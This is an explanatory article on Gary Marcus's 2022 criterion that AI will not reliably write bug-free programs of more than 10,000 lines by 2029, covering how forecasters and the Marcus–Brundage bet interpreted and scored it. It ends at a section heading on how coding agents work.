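# Gary Marcus's "10,000 lines of bug-free code" criterion for AGI by 2029

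## The challenge to Elon Musk in May 2022 and the reasons for the code criterion

The "10,000 lines of bug-free code" criterion is one of five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in May 2022 for deciding whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means a machine whose intelligence is roughly as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or folds proteins. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write a long, bug-free program for someone who could only describe it in ordinary language. The prediction was part of a bet he offered Elon Musk, who never accepted. The code criterion is still discussed, and whether AI has now met it depends heavily on how one interprets its wording.

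The exchange began on 30 May 2022, when Musk wrote on Twitter that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and that he would be "surprised if we don't have AGI by then". The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the full tweet, in which Musk also hoped for people on Mars. On 31 May, Marcus published an open letter in his newsletter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), offering to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong.

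Marcus thought he and Musk needed ground rules first, since "AGI" was too vague a term to bet on. By AGI he meant any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and has "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with coining the term in its current use, said he was happy with that definition. But the definition is too abstract to settle a bet, so Marcus turned it into five practical tests.

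### The five tests and the rule for winning

Each test is a prediction of something that AI "will not be able to" do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are, what drives them and where they conflict.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and its characters' motives, going beyond what the text literally states.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, a harder version of a cup-of-coffee test from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple.
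4. "[R]eliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", working either "from natural language specification or by interactions with a non-expert user". Marcus added in square brackets: "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count."
5. Translate any published mathematical proof, as mathematicians ordinarily write it, into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

A natural-language specification describes in ordinary words what a program must do. Libraries are collections of ready-made code that programmers use instead of writing everything themselves.

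Marcus adapted the tests in his challenge to Musk from something he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. The site soon had questions on all five tests. Marcus ordered them by difficulty for humans, from the easiest for most people to those that demand a high degree of expertise. This order does not indicate which test a machine would pass first. Almost anyone can follow a film, but few people can write a 10,000-line program, let alone a bug-free one, so a machine that failed the fourth test would be failing at something most people cannot do either.

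Musk would win if he or anyone else beat at least three of the five in 2029. Marcus reasoned that a machine that succeeded at only one or two should not be called "general". In June 2024 he added a note to the letter clarifying that a single system must pass all three, because three separate systems, each good at one thing, would obviously not be general.

Under this rule, no single test is required. An AI without a robot body could skip the kitchen test and still succeed by passing any three of the other four. If it had already passed the film and novel tests, meeting the code criterion would decide the bet.

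### Why Marcus expected AI to fail

Marcus spends most of the letter arguing against AGI by 2029 and does not argue for the code criterion separately. He points out that Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since. He also argues that intelligence is broad, and that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning or understanding language. Three further arguments relate more directly to software.

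The first of them concerns rare cases. Deep-learning systems have plenty of data on everyday situations and handle them well, which makes the whole problem look easier than it is, but they have very little data on unusual situations. People get by in those situations because they can reason from incomplete information, whereas the popular techniques of 2022 relied, in Marcus's view, more on data than on reasoning. His example was a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet after its owner "summoned" it across a mostly empty airport. Marcus and Davis had made the same point in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, an interview about their 2019 book. They said that deep learning works when future examples are fundamentally similar to the training examples, and that a car trained in one city may do badly in another.

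Marcus does not apply this to programming himself, but doing so is not hard. A long program has many places where an odd input or an unforeseen combination of settings can cause a failure, and bug-free code must avoid all of these failures.

He also argued that nobody had an adequate method for building complex cognitive systems. He wrote that engineers working on driverless cars end up playing whack-a-mole, often creating a new problem when they solve one, and that adding patch after patch only sometimes works. Programmers can debug an ordinary program by thinking through what it is doing and eliminating possible causes one by one. Neural networks are too opaque for this, so engineers fall back on collecting more data, adding layers and retraining.

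Program verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, might eventually help. Marcus objected that "in deep learning we don't yet have the tools for writing verifiable code", and he thought Musk would probably need that problem solved soon to win.

Marcus makes this last remark while discussing how to debug neural networks, so the code to be verified is most naturally the AI system itself, not a program that the system writes for a customer. The remark is therefore probably not his rationale for the code criterion. Both problems arise when an AI system writes software, though, because the user needs some assurance that the finished program is right, and the system's builders cannot provide it by inspecting the network.

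Marcus and Davis raised the same concern in their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*. In the chapter on trust, they complain that too much of AI consists of short-term solutions, code that gets a system working immediately but without the guarantees that are standard in other branches of engineering. The Economist printed a long excerpt from the chapter in *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. They write that engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton make sure it can carry five tons, and that a software engineer who expects ten million visitors a day tries to build a website that can handle fifty million. AI researchers, by contrast, tended to assume that a system is good enough if it works often enough to be useful. Marcus and Davis accept that attitude for tagging holiday photos but not for picking suspects out of surveillance footage. In the interview printed with the excerpt,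 Marcus said that machine learning is usually validated by trying things in a bunch of circumstances and hoping.

In the excerpt, software engineering is a discipline for AI researchers to learn from, not a job that AI might do. Still, the excerpt makes fairly clear why Marcus would insist on "reliably" and "bug-free" rather than ask for code that usually works.

### The figure of 10,000 and the code models of the time

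Marcus does not explain in the letter why he chose 10,000 lines, and nothing in his arguments favours that number over 5,000 or 50,000. Any of these lengths would have looked a long way off in the spring of 2022, when the best-known code-writing models worked on problems with solutions a few dozen lines long.

OpenAI's Codex was one of these models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested it on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem gave the opening of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and about eight automatic tests per problem checked the result. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 attempts had to pass. Its success rate varied widely even among these small problems. Nine in ten attempts at adding one to every number in a list succeeded, compared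 with about one in 200 at undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

Another experiment in the same paper, more relevant to length, chained 13 trivial text operations, such as converting to lower case or removing every third character, into longer and longer descriptions. Each added step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Even at a factor of two, Codex would succeed about 500 times less often on a ten-step description than on a one-step description. Chen and colleagues remarked that human programmers differ in this respect, since anyone who can correctly chain two such operations should be able to chain any number. They also found that Codex performed poorly on long or system-level specifications and sometimes called functions that did not exist.

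AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in February 2022, took on harder problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, entered it in simulations of ten programming contests, where problem statements run to several paragraphs and contestants have to devise their own algorithms. It finished on average within the top 54.3%, near the middle of the field, and solved 34.2% of a separate set of unseen problems when allowed ten submissions for each. One sample solution, which determines whether a typist could turn one string of letters into another by pressing backspace in place of some of the keys, is 26 lines long. A program that met the code criterion would be more than 380 times as long.

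The same researchers found that even a program short enough to fit on a single page could pass its tests and still be wrong, which matters for any claim of bug-free code. In earlier collections of contest problems, between 30% and 60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, because there were too few tests to catch the mistakes. Li and colleagues added tests and brought the rate down to 4% in their own collection.

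Davis reviewed AlphaCode that same month in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), which is the best available clue to why length might have mattered to the two men. He called the system's achievement astonishing. AlphaCode generated as many as a million candidate programs for a problem, ran them on the sample inputs in the problem statement, and discarded nearly all of them for giving the wrong output. Davis compared this to remarkably well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*.

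Davis expected the number of candidates to grow exponentially with the length of the program. He calculated that if a 20-line program takes a million candidates, and every further 20 lines multiplies that number by another million, then a 200-line program, the length of a standard second-year computer science assignment, takes (10^6)^10, or 10^60. He did not extend the calculation to 10,000 lines, but the same rule gives 10^3000. Davis granted that nobody could be sure of the exponential growth without testing it.

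His second worry was AlphaCode's dependence on those sample inputs and outputs. He estimated that without them its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work. This is somewhat relevant to Marcus's "non-expert user", who may well be able to explain what a program is for but is unlikely to supply test cases.

Davis does not mention a 10,000-line test in the review, and Marcus does not cite the review in his letter, so any connection between them is conjecture, though plausible. No amount of sampling would produce a correct program of 10,000 lines by luck. A system that wrote one would have to divide the work into parts, keep the parts consistent with each other, and find its own mistakes, and Marcus thought deep learning lacked these abilities. The extrapolation has an obvious weakness, however, because it applies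 only to a system that generates whole programs and discards the failures, not to one that writes a program piece by piece, runs each piece and repairs what breaks.

### The response to the offer

Other people took an interest sooner than Musk did. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's $100,000, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000 within days. In a Fortune commentary on 3 June, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the five tests and urged Musk to accept the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, tweeted that passing the tests would mean real progress. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager beside an earlier, related bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Marcus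 told VentureBeat (*Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*, 2022) that he would also welcome a public debate, "with or without cash on the line".

Musk did not answer. Two weeks after the letter, the blogger Scott Alexander still described the bet as "purely hypothetical" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022), but noted that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win.

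Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that Musk also did not reply to two later offers, each of a million dollars, over predictions from April 2024 and August 2026. (The sum in the title of Marcus's 2024 letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, is ten times larger.) The code criterion became part of a wager only in December 2024, when Marcus and Miles Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), included it word for word among the tasks they were betting on. Brundage, who took the other side, had co-authored the Codex paper.

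## What the criterion demands, and how forecasters reworded it

Marcus's letter gives no procedure for judging the code criterion. It does not specify how many programs an AI must write, who would check them for bugs, or how thoroughly. Anyone judging whether an AI has met the criterion must first interpret it, and some interpretations are far harder to satisfy than others.

### Who gives the instructions

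The AI may work from a natural-language specification or with a non-expert user. Marcus predicts that AI will manage neither, so success by either route would prove him wrong. An AI that works well from written specifications therefore need not cope with non-experts, and the wording doesn't rule out a specification written by an expert.

The criterion doesn't define how much detail the specification may contain. When Astral Codex Ten readers discussed the test in June 2022, one contrasted "write me a program that does X" with a list of five hundred precise requirements. Whoever writes such a list has already made most of the design decisions. Another reader remarked that the hard part of software development is often communicating and refining requirements. An AI working with a non-expert has to do that part too, by asking useful questions and noticing when the answers conflict.

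Unstated requirements are a problem even with a long specification. *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* is a market about a 2,000-line program on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In December 2024, its author tried to settle the terms. The AI would get a prompt of more than 3,000 words and return at least 2,000 lines that compiled, ran and had an interface a person could use. Another update that day gave 500 lines instead. The author still reserved the right to add requirements that the prompt implied but did not state, but promised to be extremely generous to the AI in close cases.

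### Length and libraries

A line count depends on the programming language and on whether one counts comments, blank lines and tests. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware on behalf of all the others. They first wrote a working prototype in 5,700 lines of Haskell, then rewrote it by hand in 8,700 lines of C. At that ratio, a 10,000-line C program would need only about 6,500 lines in Haskell. A reader's comment on *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review of forecasts, also objects that 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages.

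Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A website with two hundred similar forms can be longer than a kernel and much easier to write. Marcus asks for a cook who can work in an "arbitrary" kitchen and for the translation of "arbitrary" proofs, but he does not ask for arbitrary programs, so it is unclear whether an AI must handle any program a customer might want or only ordinary ones. The word "reliably" suggests a fairly wide range, since an AI that could write only one kind of program would not be reliable in any useful sense.

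The library clause, which excludes "gluing together code from existing libraries", has at least three possible meanings. It could forbid libraries altogether, which would exclude nearly all modern software. It could mean that library code does not count towards the 10,000 lines. Or it could exclude programs whose own code does little except pass data from one library to another. The second and third meanings are compatible and the most sensible: the AI must write more than 10,000 lines itself, and those lines must implement a substantial part of what the program does. The clause leaves unclear whether library code that a model reproduces from memory would count.

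### The chance of having no bugs

"Bug-free" is by far the most demanding term. If bugs occur independently, at an average density of *d* per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has 10*d* bugs on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, then gives a probability of e^(−10*d*) that it has none.

| Bugs per 1,000 lines | Average number in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
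|---|---|---|
| 17 | 170 | about 10^−74 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |

To have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 bug-free lines, a programmer must average no more than one bug per 95,000 lines. A 99% chance requires a rate of about one per million.

The density of 17 comes from the seL4 kernel. Student projects that used the kernel and work on moving it to another type of processor had turned up 16 defects before the team began checking the C code by mathematical proof. The proof then exposed 144 more, or about 17 per 1,000 lines. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof covered 7,500 lines. Counting only those lines raises the figure to 19.

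seL4 was only one program, and a new one, and software that customers have used for years should have fewer bugs left. But ordinary bug counts include only the bugs that somebody has found, whereas completing the proof meant resolving every departure from the specification. Even at a hundredth of seL4's bug rate at that stage, code would be bug-free less than one time in five.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes bugs occur independently. An AI that wrote nine flawless 10,000-line programs and one with a hundred bugs would average one bug per 1,000 lines, yet 90% of its programs would be bug-free, not the 0.005% the formula gives. To decide whether an AI meets the criterion, one therefore has to know how its bugs are spread across programs as well as their average density.

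Marcus does not say what success rate counts as "reliably" either. An evaluator who wanted to be 95% confident that an AI succeeds at least 90% of the time would need to see 29 flawless programs in a row. For a success rate of at least 99%, the evaluator would need to see 299.

### Why tests are not enough

Somebody would also have to confirm that each program had no bugs, which running test cases cannot do. A program that only adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Testers can try only a tiny sample, and a bug may lie outside it.

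Hidden tests help because a programmer who cannot see them cannot tailor the code to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses such tests in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI models reimplement whole programs. But a program that passes hidden tests may still fail on other inputs.

Testing also misses simple bugs. Klein and colleagues found that simple typing errors made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs in a part of the seL4 work that they had already tested relatively well. One bug in the C code involved the value 255, which the hardware uses to signal "no interrupt". Most of the kernel checked for this value correctly, but one place checked for a null value instead. Many of the bugs had similarly simple causes but could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

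Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a program meets a precise specification on every input. The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel call does, but not how. They then proved that every step the C program can take corresponds to a step the specification allows, and that the two end in matching states. Because this holds for every step, the program never departs from the specification, no matter how long it runs or whether the user's software is faulty or malicious. The proof connects the program to the abstract specification through an intermediate one derived from the Haskell prototype, and a computer checked all of its about 200,000 lines of proof script.

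The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, including the prototype, and about 20 on the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Adding one new feature, which altered less than 5% of the code, required about a person-year of re-verification. That much work would be a problem if a non-expert user kept changing the requirements.

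Even then, the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. On a slide, Klein and colleagues qualified the claim "0 bugs" with an asterisk and the footnote "conditions apply". Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, they report a proof that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code.

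A deeper limit is that the specification itself may be wrong, and no proof can detect a specification that consistently describes the wrong program. The 2009 paper accepts the cynic's point that a verified program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". The first stage of the proof did help, leading to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design. The abstract specification is also easier to review than the C code, because it is only a third as long when both are in the same notation.

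Marcus's criterion starts from ordinary language, so someone, or some AI, has to translate the customer's words into a formal specification before anything can be proved. A non-expert could not check that translation. Formal verification could therefore show that a 10,000-line program is bug-free relative to the specification, but not that the specification matches what the customer meant.

The seL4 kernel shows what people can do near this length. A team of specialists wrote it, using their own specification, and spent years on the proof. It would still fail Marcus's test because it has fewer than 10,000 lines.

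### No bugs, or no more than a person's

"Bug-free" can therefore mean either that the finished program contains no bugs at all (the strict reading) or that it contains no more bugs than a competent programmer's version would (the human-standard reading).

Marcus's wording supports the strict reading, but his purpose arguably supports holding AI to a human standard. He defined AGI by reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans, and an AI that matched good programmers in every respect could still fail the strict test, since they would fail it too. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that people cannot consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines, certainly not without testing. One suggested that a precise enough definition of "bug-free" would itself take 10,000 lines.

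Another reader defended the strict test, arguing that people also make mistakes when they multiply ten-digit numbers, yet a machine as good as a person at each small part of the job should do the whole of it without trouble. The analogy is only partly convincing, because multiplication has a known procedure that always gives the right answer, and there is no such procedure for turning a customer's description into a program.

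The human-standard reading is also incomplete, because it does not specify which human or how much time that person gets. At the bug density of the seL4 team's code before the proof, a 10,000-line program would contain about 170 bugs. Given many more years, the same team removed every bug that its proof could detect. A fair comparison would probably use a professional working to an ordinary deadline with the usual tests, and give the AI the same opportunity to run and repair its code. Marcus's wording does not rule out such repairs, since it concerns the finished code.

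### The forecasting questions

Forecasters had to choose among these readings, or at least write questions that someone could settle. Matthew Barnett put all five tests on Metaculus in June 2022. In its report on his questions, Astral Codex Ten shortened the code criterion to writing bug-free code of 10,000 or more lines from natural-language specifications, omitting "reliably", the non-expert user and the library clause. The Metaculus question's title keeps "reliably", "bug-free" and the length, and sets a deadline of the end of 2029, but also omits the non-expert user and the library clause.

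The Metaculus question about the cook shows how to turn such a test into rules. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a market that copies its terms, requires a robot to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three unfamiliar kitchens, with a failure rate of no more than 1%. A failure is anything that prevents the robot from making the intended edible dish, so a slightly overcooked carrot presumably does not count. Metaculus administrators decide doubtful cases. Twenty dishes are too few to establish a 1% failure rate, since a robot that ruins 5% of its dishes would still have a 36% chance of making all twenty successfully. On the strict reading of the code criterion, allowing 1% of 10,000-line programs to fail would mean about one bug per million lines.

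Metaculus's forecast on the code question rose from 90% in October 2024 to 95% by September 2025. The 90% figure appeared in a list beside Anthony's *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030*, an older question that had closed at 63%. In January 2025, the Metaculus page for *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also showed a 96% forecast that AI would pass more than two of Marcus's five tests before 2030.

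LordNPython (2023) posed a related question, *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, about programs of 50,000 or more lines. That is at least five times Marcus's length, but the programs only had to be "working". The 38 forecasters settled on July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, about a year after it opened, so it never showed whether "working" was easier to judge than "bug-free".

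Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* rewords the criterion most explicitly. Its author called "bug-free" silly and untestable, and instead required that the AI's program have no more bugs than a human's implementation. If the AI's version had many small bugs and the human's had a few serious ones, the author would decide which was better. The author also set aside the library clause, asking whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, and allowed libraries to the extent that human programmers normally use them.

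Further clarifications made the market's criterion even easier to satisfy. The AI may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once, roughly as a hired consultant would. It only has to manage typical projects, such as a website or a library of data structures, and may fail at highly secure code or an efficient optimising compiler. The author's standard is the median programmer at a large technology company. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line*, which concerned restructuring existing code, was stricter about method and required the improvements "in one go".

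In July 2025 traders gave the softened question an 80% chance. Any AI that passed Marcus's test on the strict reading would also pass the softened version, so those traders should have given Marcus's own wording a chance of at most 80%. Their estimate for it could have been far lower.

It is odd, then, that Metaculus forecasters gave a higher probability to a question with "bug-free" in its title. The two sites have different users, and play-money traders have little reason to tie up their stakes until 2030 to correct a price that is somewhat too low. But the most likely explanation is that many Metaculus forecasters did not take "bug-free" literally. They were predicting how an administrator would settle the question, and few would have expected that person to demand proof that 10,000 lines contained no mistake. The 95% is good evidence that they expected AI to write long programs to a professional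 standard by 2030, but very weak evidence that they expected those programs to have no bugs.

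## The Marcus–Brundage bet of December 2024 and how it has been scored

Musk never took up the code criterion, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, did. Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus announced a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

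Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Neither was betting on what he hoped would happen. Brundage expects very rapid progress by default but is not sure it is ideal, and thinks there should be "brakes". Marcus also worries about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values does not keep up.

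### The ten tasks

The bet reuses four of the five tests from the challenge to Musk: the film, the novel, the code and the mathematical proofs. Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and neither man wanted the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, so they left out anything that involved physical action, including the cooking test.

They sorted the tasks into three levels of human ability:

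- Four that one might expect of ordinary adults: following a film, understanding a novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two that require a human expert's abilities: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and the code criterion.
- Four at the limits of the most proficient humans: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and the translation of proofs into a form that a computer can check.

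The code criterion is task six. Its wording, including the library clause, is the same as in May 2022, although Marcus and Brundage date the essays they drew on to 2023 and 2024.

The coding task's place in the middle group slightly favours the human-standard reading of "bug-free". If the task calls for the abilities of a human expert, requiring no bugs at all seems too strict, because experts cannot reliably meet that standard themselves. But the two men may have sorted the tasks by the kind of skill involved, without considering how often experts succeed.

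### What the judges may decide

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will settle the bet. Marcus and Brundage did not name any judges in the announcement. They gave the panel "broad discretion", freedom to consult anyone, and as much time as it needs, perhaps months. The bet runs to the end of 2027, so the decision could easily come in 2028.

The judges must assess whether a task is technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, "say, 1 million dollars of compute + 10 person-weeks of effort". An AI should not fail a task just because nobody saw a commercial reason to attempt it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the builders may tailor a system somewhat to a task, since people also need to see films before they can write a great screenplay. This rule is looser than the one in the challenge to Musk, which required a single system to pass all three tests.

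It is unclear whether the cost guide covers one program or a whole demonstration of reliability. If the judges wanted 29 flawless programs in a row and the guide covered all of them, each program would get about $34,000 of compute and 14 hours of human work. If the guide covered only one, that program would get the full million dollars and ten weeks. Neither budget would be enough for people to prove the code correct by hand, so an AI would have to do most of the checking. The seL4 team spent a person-year on re-verification for a single new feature, roughly five times the ten weeks in the guide.

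Marcus and Brundage did revise the proof task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, they added a footnote that softened and clarified the terms. The AI now has to handle only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within a limited amount of further reading. It passes if it translates 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. They also clarified that the results of the obituary task should match the length and quality of obituaries in the New York Times.

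The code criterion has no such footnote. The judges could borrow the format of the proof task and require the AI to turn 20 specifications into 20 bug-free programs. This would be a fairly demanding test of "reliably", since an AI that succeeded 86% of the time would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the judges would still have to define "bug-free".

In the comments on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader wrote that task six needed a better specification, because an operating-system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the newsletter platform. The same reader claimed that 10,000 lines of Prolog, a compact logic-programming language, can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol, a wordy business language. The reader suggested no remedy, since it is hard to specify the task better without prescribing a particular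 program.

Another reader complained that the bet was open to cherry-picking, since an AI might produce one legal brief without invented cases by chance. The objection is fair for the legal task but weaker for the code criterion, because that criterion begins with the word "reliably".

Marcus answered a different question, about films with ambiguous endings, by saying that the judges had broad discretion and that "we aren't expecting machines to be magic". He added that he was not a judge himself. If the panel took the same attitude to software, it would probably excuse errors that resulted from vague customer instructions, but it is harder to guess whether it would excuse ordinary bugs.

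### What the odds imply

Taken at face value, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if his probability of winning is above about 91%. He stands to gain $2,000 or lose $20,000, so if *p* is his probability of winning, he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20/22.

The same odds favor Marcus if he has more than a 9% chance of winning, so he would have reason to accept them whether he was nearly certain that AI would fail or thought it would probably succeed. He and Brundage therefore warned against inferring Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect only Brundage's strong confidence.

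The money is weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than it would be in an ordinary bet, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. Charities receive $22,000 in either case, and the winner picks them. Suppose Brundage would have given away his $20,000 anyway, and values a dollar to Marcus's charity half as much as a dollar to his own. His break-even probability of winning then falls from 91% to about 82%. If he valued both charities equally, he would have nothing to lose. Marcus and Brundage said they made the bet to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion, not for financial gain.

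In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus 83%. At those odds, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average, counting the stakes at face value.

Yet the same site's forecasts for several of Marcus's individual tasks were high. They put the chance of AI answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99% and of translating arbitrary proofs at 90%, and the forecast for the code question had been 90% a few months earlier. Part of the difference is the deadline, since the bet ends two years before those questions do. Most of the rest probably comes from the three tasks that mention prizes. An AI that fails the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks can pass at most seven of the ten, so Brundage loses even if it writes perfect software. An Astral Codex Ten reader also pointed out that the bet requires at least one success among those three.

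| Prize-level tasks passed | Other tasks needed, out of seven | Can AI fail the code criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than there are | Brundage loses anyway |
| 1 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 6 | Yes, if it passes the other six |
| 3 | 5 | Yes, with one other failure allowed |

A rough calculation reproduces the Metaculus forecast. Suppose AI has a 9% chance on each of the three prize-level tasks and a 95% chance on each of the other seven, including the code criterion, and that the outcomes are independent. Brundage's chance of winning is then about 18%. Raising the chance on code to 100% would add less than one percentage point, whereas doubling the chance on each prize-level task would raise the total to about 34%. Independence is unrealistic, because an AI good enough to write a Pulitzer-calibre book would probably pass most of the easier tasks too. But under any plausible numbers, the forecast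 for the bet is weak evidence of whether AI will meet the code criterion.

If AI failed the code task, however, it would have to pass at least two of the prize-level tasks for Brundage to win, and in the same example his chance would drop below 2%.

Several readers of the announcement thought Marcus had got a good deal, since a machine that could win a Nobel prize would be well beyond ordinary human intelligence. One wanted to join his side even if Brundage needed only six or seven successes to win. With a threshold of six, Marcus could lose even if AI failed the prize tasks, and a failure on code alone would not be enough for him to win.

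### The score at the end of 2025

The day after the announcement, Marcus forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He listed this among his high-confidence predictions and added that he "wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved". He was similarly confident that AI agents would remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses.

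A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted the forecast as correct. He wrote that no system had solved more than four tasks, "or maybe any". He also counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either.

jessicata, an outside reviewer who assesses AI predictions on LessWrong every year, rated Marcus's forecast about the tasks "Correct" in *2025 in AI predictions*, because AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four. jessicata gave no separate judgement on software.

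One commenter disputed that point, quoting the code criterion in full and writing that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, "can probably pass this one". The comment gives no example of such a program and does not explain how anyone would check it for bugs, so it is an informed impression at best. Even if the commenter was right, Marcus's forecast would stand, because refuting it required one system to solve five tasks, and code and reading comprehension are only two of them.

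Marcus therefore won that round easily, but his forecast allowed for a great deal of progress. Although the result is good evidence against AGI in 2025, it provides almost no evidence about task six.

### Marcus's tally in September 2026, and Brundage's position

On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which is also the deadline of the Brundage bet. None of the ten tasks is physical, so Brundage would win if Musk were right. Two days later Marcus replied that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

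The score is lower than it may seem, because even after eight months of further progress since the end of 2025, Marcus counted no more successes than jessicata, who sided with him, had tentatively allowed for that year. He did not go through the tasks one by one. He said machines still make things up, which bears on the obituaries and legal briefs, and still struggle to write Pulitzer-worthy novels and articles, but he gave no example concerning software.

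Marcus can defend the tally by holding AI to the full wording, including "reliably" and "bug-free", so that an impressive demonstration does not count. On the strict reading of the code criterion, a zero for task six is reasonable until someone produces a run of programs and shows that they contain no bugs. If the criterion is read as a human standard, he would have to compare AI-written programs with those of competent programmers, which he cannot do in a one-line tally.

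Brundage's position rests more on the general trend. jessicata's review quotes him as saying in 2025 that he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", with "very big stuff" before then. He introduced that forecast with "very roughly", which fits a little awkwardly with a bet that needs 91% confidence at face value. He also didn't specify which respects he meant. A system could be superhuman at programming, mathematics and research and still write mediocre novels, and Brundage would then need the Nobel task and all seven tasks that don't involve a prize. He also forecast that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive in 2025, which jessicata judged likely false.

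Opinion has moved towards Brundage since Metaculus gave him a 17% chance. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Such an AI would very probably pass eight of the ten tasks, so the group's forecast implies Brundage has at least two to four times the chance Metaculus gave him. Even the top of the range is well short of 91%, although he could also win with a less capable system.

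Tadepalli thinks the group is too optimistic about how fast AI will progress. Its forecast relies on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but he argues that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress say that other fields need data that is hard to collect, and that a superhuman AI researcher would not automatically overcome the shortage. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible for "fuzzy" tasks, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm view. If it exists, it is more likely to make Brundage lose on the novel and the screenplay than on the code, because an AI can run a program and see at least some of its mistakes.

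## Coding agents measured against the criterion in 2025 and 2026

In the tests of 2021 and 2022, Codex and AlphaCode wrote whole programs and never repaired one that failed. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary programming tools and repairs code that fails. Software around the model, called a harness, runs the commands the model chooses and sends back the results.

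### How a coding agent works

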